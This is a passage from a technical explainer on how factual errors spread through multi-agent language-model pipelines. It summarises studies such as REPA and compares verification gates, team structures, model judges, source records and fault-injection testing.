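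The model predicts that 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6% of errors will survive all three gates, but 16.2% did. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the gates catch errors independently. If they did, together they would have caught 89.4% of the errors, but they caught 76.9%, only 1.5 points more than the first gate alone. A figure in an unusual format or unit can get past every gate that uses the same matching rule. These results support the advice to check early, but they also mean that more gates of the same kind would add little.

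### Predicting the final change from each agent's response

*From Local Errors to System Failures* presents a more general model called REPA, which uses measurements of individual agents to predict how strongly an error will affect a team's final output. The researchers run the team twice on the same question, injecting an error into one run and keeping all other settings identical. A language model acting as an observer then compares the two versions of every agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 in each of four categories: factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.

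From many such pairs, REPA fits two relations for each agent:

change in input = A × (changes in the original material and in other agents' messages)

change in output = M × (change in input)

With a single category, A and M would consist of ordinary numbers. If an agent's output typically changes by 0.4 when its input changes by 0.5, M is 0.8. With four categories, M is a table of 16 numbers, because a factual error in the input may also make the output less relevant.

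For a new question, the researchers measure only the change where the error enters. REPA predicts the first agent's response, uses that prediction as input for the next agent, and continues to the end of the workflow. This resembles the composition rule for Lipschitz constants, but uses typical measured responses instead of worst-case limits. The fitted responses are therefore not certified bounds, and the output can change by more than REPA predicts.

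The tests used three Qwen models in six workflows, with questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. REPA predicted how strongly errors would propagate under each condition, and its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measurements, where 1 means the same order. Direct regression, which fits a single relation between the initial and final changes, reached 0.47. It didn't distinguish an error in material that every agent reads from an error given to one agent. Those two cases have very different effects, so some of REPA's advantage may come from accounting for where the error entered.

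REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.23 compared with 0.25 for direct regression. In a separate test across ten subjects, its rank correlation for questions about photosynthesis was 0.82, but its predictions were off by 0.39 on average. It is therefore better suited to finding the weakest point in a team than to predicting how much damage an error will do.

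REPA can be used to choose which agent should receive retrieved evidence, meaning passages that a search program finds in a document collection and adds to the prompt. Giving evidence to only the agent REPA selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. It was also more accurate, and used fewer tokens, than giving the same passages to the agents at the start of the workflow. Giving them to every agent used far more tokens and was clearly more accurate with only one of the three models.

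These runs contained no injected errors, so they show that retrieval improves ordinary answers but not that it stops an error from spreading. The comparison also didn't include a randomly chosen agent. Much of the 19-point gain may come from having evidence at all.

### Branches and feedback

An error can grow even if every link in a team weakens it. Suppose an analyst passes on 0.8 of any change in a researcher's summary, and a writer passes on 0.9 of any change in the analyst's message. This path passes on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the original change. If the writer also reads the summary directly and passes on 0.5 of the change from there, the total is

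0.72 + 0.5 = 1.22

The final change is 22% larger than the original one. In the Boeing example, the writer might see $71.2 billion in both the researcher's summary and the analyst's calculation, and take the second as confirmation of the first.

The sum assumes that both paths push the output in the same direction. If the writer received the true figure through one path and the false one through the other, it might detect the contradiction and correct the error. REPA doesn't allow negative factors, so it can represent such a correction only as a weaker link.

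Feedback sends an agent's output back to agents that have already contributed. REPA treats each round of feedback as a new set of agents, which turns the loop into a longer chain. An error in the original prompt enters again in every round, so the change builds up as errors do over the steps of a long task. If 0.6 of the previous round's change carries over each time, the change levels off, but if 1.1 times the change carries over, each round adds more than the last. A real score can't rise above 1, so this kind of calculation is useful only while the changes are small.

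Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model feedback as the spread of a false claim. Let β be the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round, and δ the chance that an agent drops it. A claim that few agents hold will tend to spread if

β × ρ > δ

The spectral radius ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If each agent reads the messages of k others, ρ equals k, so five agents that all read each other give a ρ of 4. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, the expected number of agents holding the claim is multiplied by 1 − 0.3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.1 in each early round. If better checking raised δ to 0.5, the multiplier would fall to 0.9 and the claim would tend to die out.

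Xie and colleagues fitted this model to experiments with four types of network and found δ between 0 and 0.025. Agents hardly ever dropped a false claim after adopting it, so even a small β would let the claim spread through a loop. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the condition is never met, but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. The condition therefore applies to growth through repeated exchanges, not to the sequential case that Singh and Pawar studied.

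### Sequential, voting, debate and supervised teams

In the REPA experiments, where an error entered affected accuracy more than most differences in design did. A factual error in material that all agents read lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average across the six workflows, depending on the model. An error given to just one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Voting can overrule one misinformed agent, but it can't correct an error that every voter has read.

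The system's design still affected how much accuracy it lost. When the error was in the shared material, one model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages freely, but only from 34% to 28% with feedback over a limited number of rounds. The largest model was the most accurate without injected errors, but it still lost between 21 and 33 percentage points with them.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of agents with single agents on six sets of tasks, giving both the same computing budget. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. A supervised team had a coordinator that assigned the work and combined the results. In a debate team, the agents exchanged messages directly over several rounds. The table shows the change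 in success rate relative to a single agent, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Independent | Supervised | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Searching the web | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in a game | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because agents could study filings, news and operations separately. They did badly at planning, where each step depended on the last. In one case, a team assigned separate agents to look up a recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, although a single agent could do it all in three short steps. On average across all the tasks, teams did about as well as single agents.

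The study also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, debate teams 7.8 times and supervised teams 4.4 times. Google Research's blog post about the work, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The revised paper instead defines these figures as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which the researchers estimated from the text the agents produced. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. When the statistical analysis accounted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, the amplification figure had no clear relation to success.

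The studies seem to disagree about whether supervision limits errors. Kim and colleagues found that supervised teams amplified errors the least, which they attribute to the coordinator catching errors before it combines the results. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a false claim in a network with a central hub eventually reached every agent. Both results are plausible, because a coordinator can stop a worker's error but can also send its own to everyone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the manager had given the group the wrong task at the start in 20% of the failed runs it examined from one system, CaptainAgent.

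Studies also disagree about what happens to errors in sequential teams. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third, which suggests that later agents removed errors. Their agents all saw the original question and every earlier answer, and the questions covered general topics that a model may have learned about in training. Singh and Pawar's later agents saw only the previous message and couldn't have learned a company's costs in training. But factual accuracy in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents may have removed doubtful claims while losing or distorting some correct ones.

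### Language models as measuring instruments

Many of these measurements depend on a language model's judgement, so errors in the judge can look like errors in the agents. The REPA researchers tested their observer, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, on 200 pairs of answers by comparing its scores with the average of scores from GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for invented content. On invented content, even the two reference models' agreement with each other was only 0.75. Judgements about faithfulness to sources were even less consistent and depended on the wording of the judge's instructions.

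High agreement is also limited evidence of accuracy, because the reference scores came from models rather than people, and the models may share mistakes. The test also doesn't cover the earlier measurements behind the main REPA result. In those measurements, the observer received information about the intended error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. That information might still have biased it toward reporting a change. The same observer supplied the data for both fitting and testing REPA, so a consistent bias could make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

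A judge may also measure the wrong quality. Singh and Pawar had a model rate the reports for internal consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. Reports from the team with gates scored 3.93. Reports from a team with a single check at the end scored 4.44, although far more of them contained false figures. The judge had no access to the true figures, so a coherent report built on a false number could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

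Model judges are more reliable when they check a narrow question against a reference answer, such as whether the final answer names the right city, than when they estimate how much a message changed or how much of it an agent invented. A simple matching program can replace the judge for checking numbers, though it may miss a correct figure in an unfamiliar format.

### Checks between agents

Singh and Pawar compared their three gates with a single check at the end and with no checks. Without checks, 60.7% of the wrong figures remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with the end check and 16.2% with the gates. The share of reports free of injected errors was 18.6% without checks, 20.0% with the end check and 68.6% with the gates.

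They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the final check could only flag errors, while the gates could have them corrected, so the experiment doesn't show how well a final check would work if it sent the report back to the researcher. Such a system would also have to redo the analyst's and writer's work, though.

The gates added little delay, about 0.9 seconds in total, and only one of their 266 interventions was a false alarm. In about a third of the interventions, however, the next agent left out the wrong figure without inserting the right one. The gates also relied on reference values that the researchers already had. In ordinary use, another program would have to extract those values from the filings, and it could make the same mistakes as the researcher agent.

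Checks that need a language model take longer, and the next agent normally has to wait for them. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this wait by letting the next agent start while a monitor checks the previous one's output. If the monitor detects an error with high confidence, the system returns to a saved state and reruns the agent with an explanation of what went wrong. The monitor uses a different model from the agent because a model often misses flaws in its own reasoning. Liang and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.5% on their tests. The method is unsafe when the next agent can't undo its actions, because it may act before the monitor finishes.

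### Independent evidence and source records

A reviewer without the original evidence can judge only whether a claim is plausible, not check that it is correct. Singh and Pawar gave five models the researcher's altered text without the filings. The weakest model found 51% of the wrong figures and the strongest found 87%. Most of the models had more trouble with dollar amounts than with percentages, because a company's costs can be far from the true value and still look normal.

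Agents don't always use the evidence available to them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs from their first error to the visible failure, typically across five recorded steps. In 90% of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, the record contained evidence against the error, but the agents hadn't used it. Because this figure covers only failed runs, it doesn't show how often evidence helped in other runs. It suggests that a reviewer needs an explicit instruction to compare each important claim with its source before approving the text.

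The evidence used to check a claim also has to be independent of the error. Rereading the researcher's summary gives a reviewer no new evidence, and a reviewer that reads the same faulty document as the researcher may repeat the document's mistake. It is better to check an important figure against a second source than to have a second agent read the same one.

Source records make this comparison easier. The researcher attaches the document and page to every figure, and later agents record which figures they used in each calculation or statement. The reviewer of the Boeing report could then look up the $71.2 billion directly. If that figure turned out to be wrong, the system could correct it and use the records to find and revise the 8.3% and the sentence about cost headwinds, which both depended on it.

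Xie and colleagues built a related system that tracks claims in the messages between agents and intervenes when it finds a false one. In their own evaluation, they report that it prevented the false claim from taking hold in the final state in at least 89% of runs, without changing which agents communicate with each other. Singh and Pawar didn't test source records or other structured handoffs, so their results can't show whether records would work better than gates.

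A source record shows where to check a claim but doesn't prove it. An agent can misread the right page or cite one that doesn't exist, so a program, another agent or a person still has to check the source. Checking every claim may take too long, so it makes sense to start with figures that many later statements depend on.

### Injecting faults on purpose

Engineers can test these measures by deliberately inserting errors and tracing what happens to them. As *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. It mentions several tools for inserting errors, including AgentChaos, which alters the responses a model sends to an agent, and ReliabilityBench, which makes the programs an agent relies on fail in controlled ways.

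A useful test injects the same error at different handoffs, with and without the checks, and records whether it reaches the final output. It should include errors in both shared material and single messages, because the REPA results suggest that a team can withstand one kind and fail badly on the other. The engineers also need runs without injected errors to count false alarms and see how much the outputs vary even without them.

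Fault injection can also test whether a monitoring method finds the source of a problem. When the REPA researchers disabled a known agent, their method identified it 77% of the time. Picking the agent whose own behaviour had changed most was correct only 43% of the time, because agents further along the chain also change when they receive bad input.

Even if none of 100 injected errors reaches the final output, the true rate at which errors get through could still be about 3%. At that rate, about one in 20 sets of 100 tests would show no errors getting through. The result also applies only to errors like those tested. Singh and Pawar changed amounts by at least 15%, and they expect their gates, which accept differences of up to 2%, to catch a smaller share of errors below 5%.
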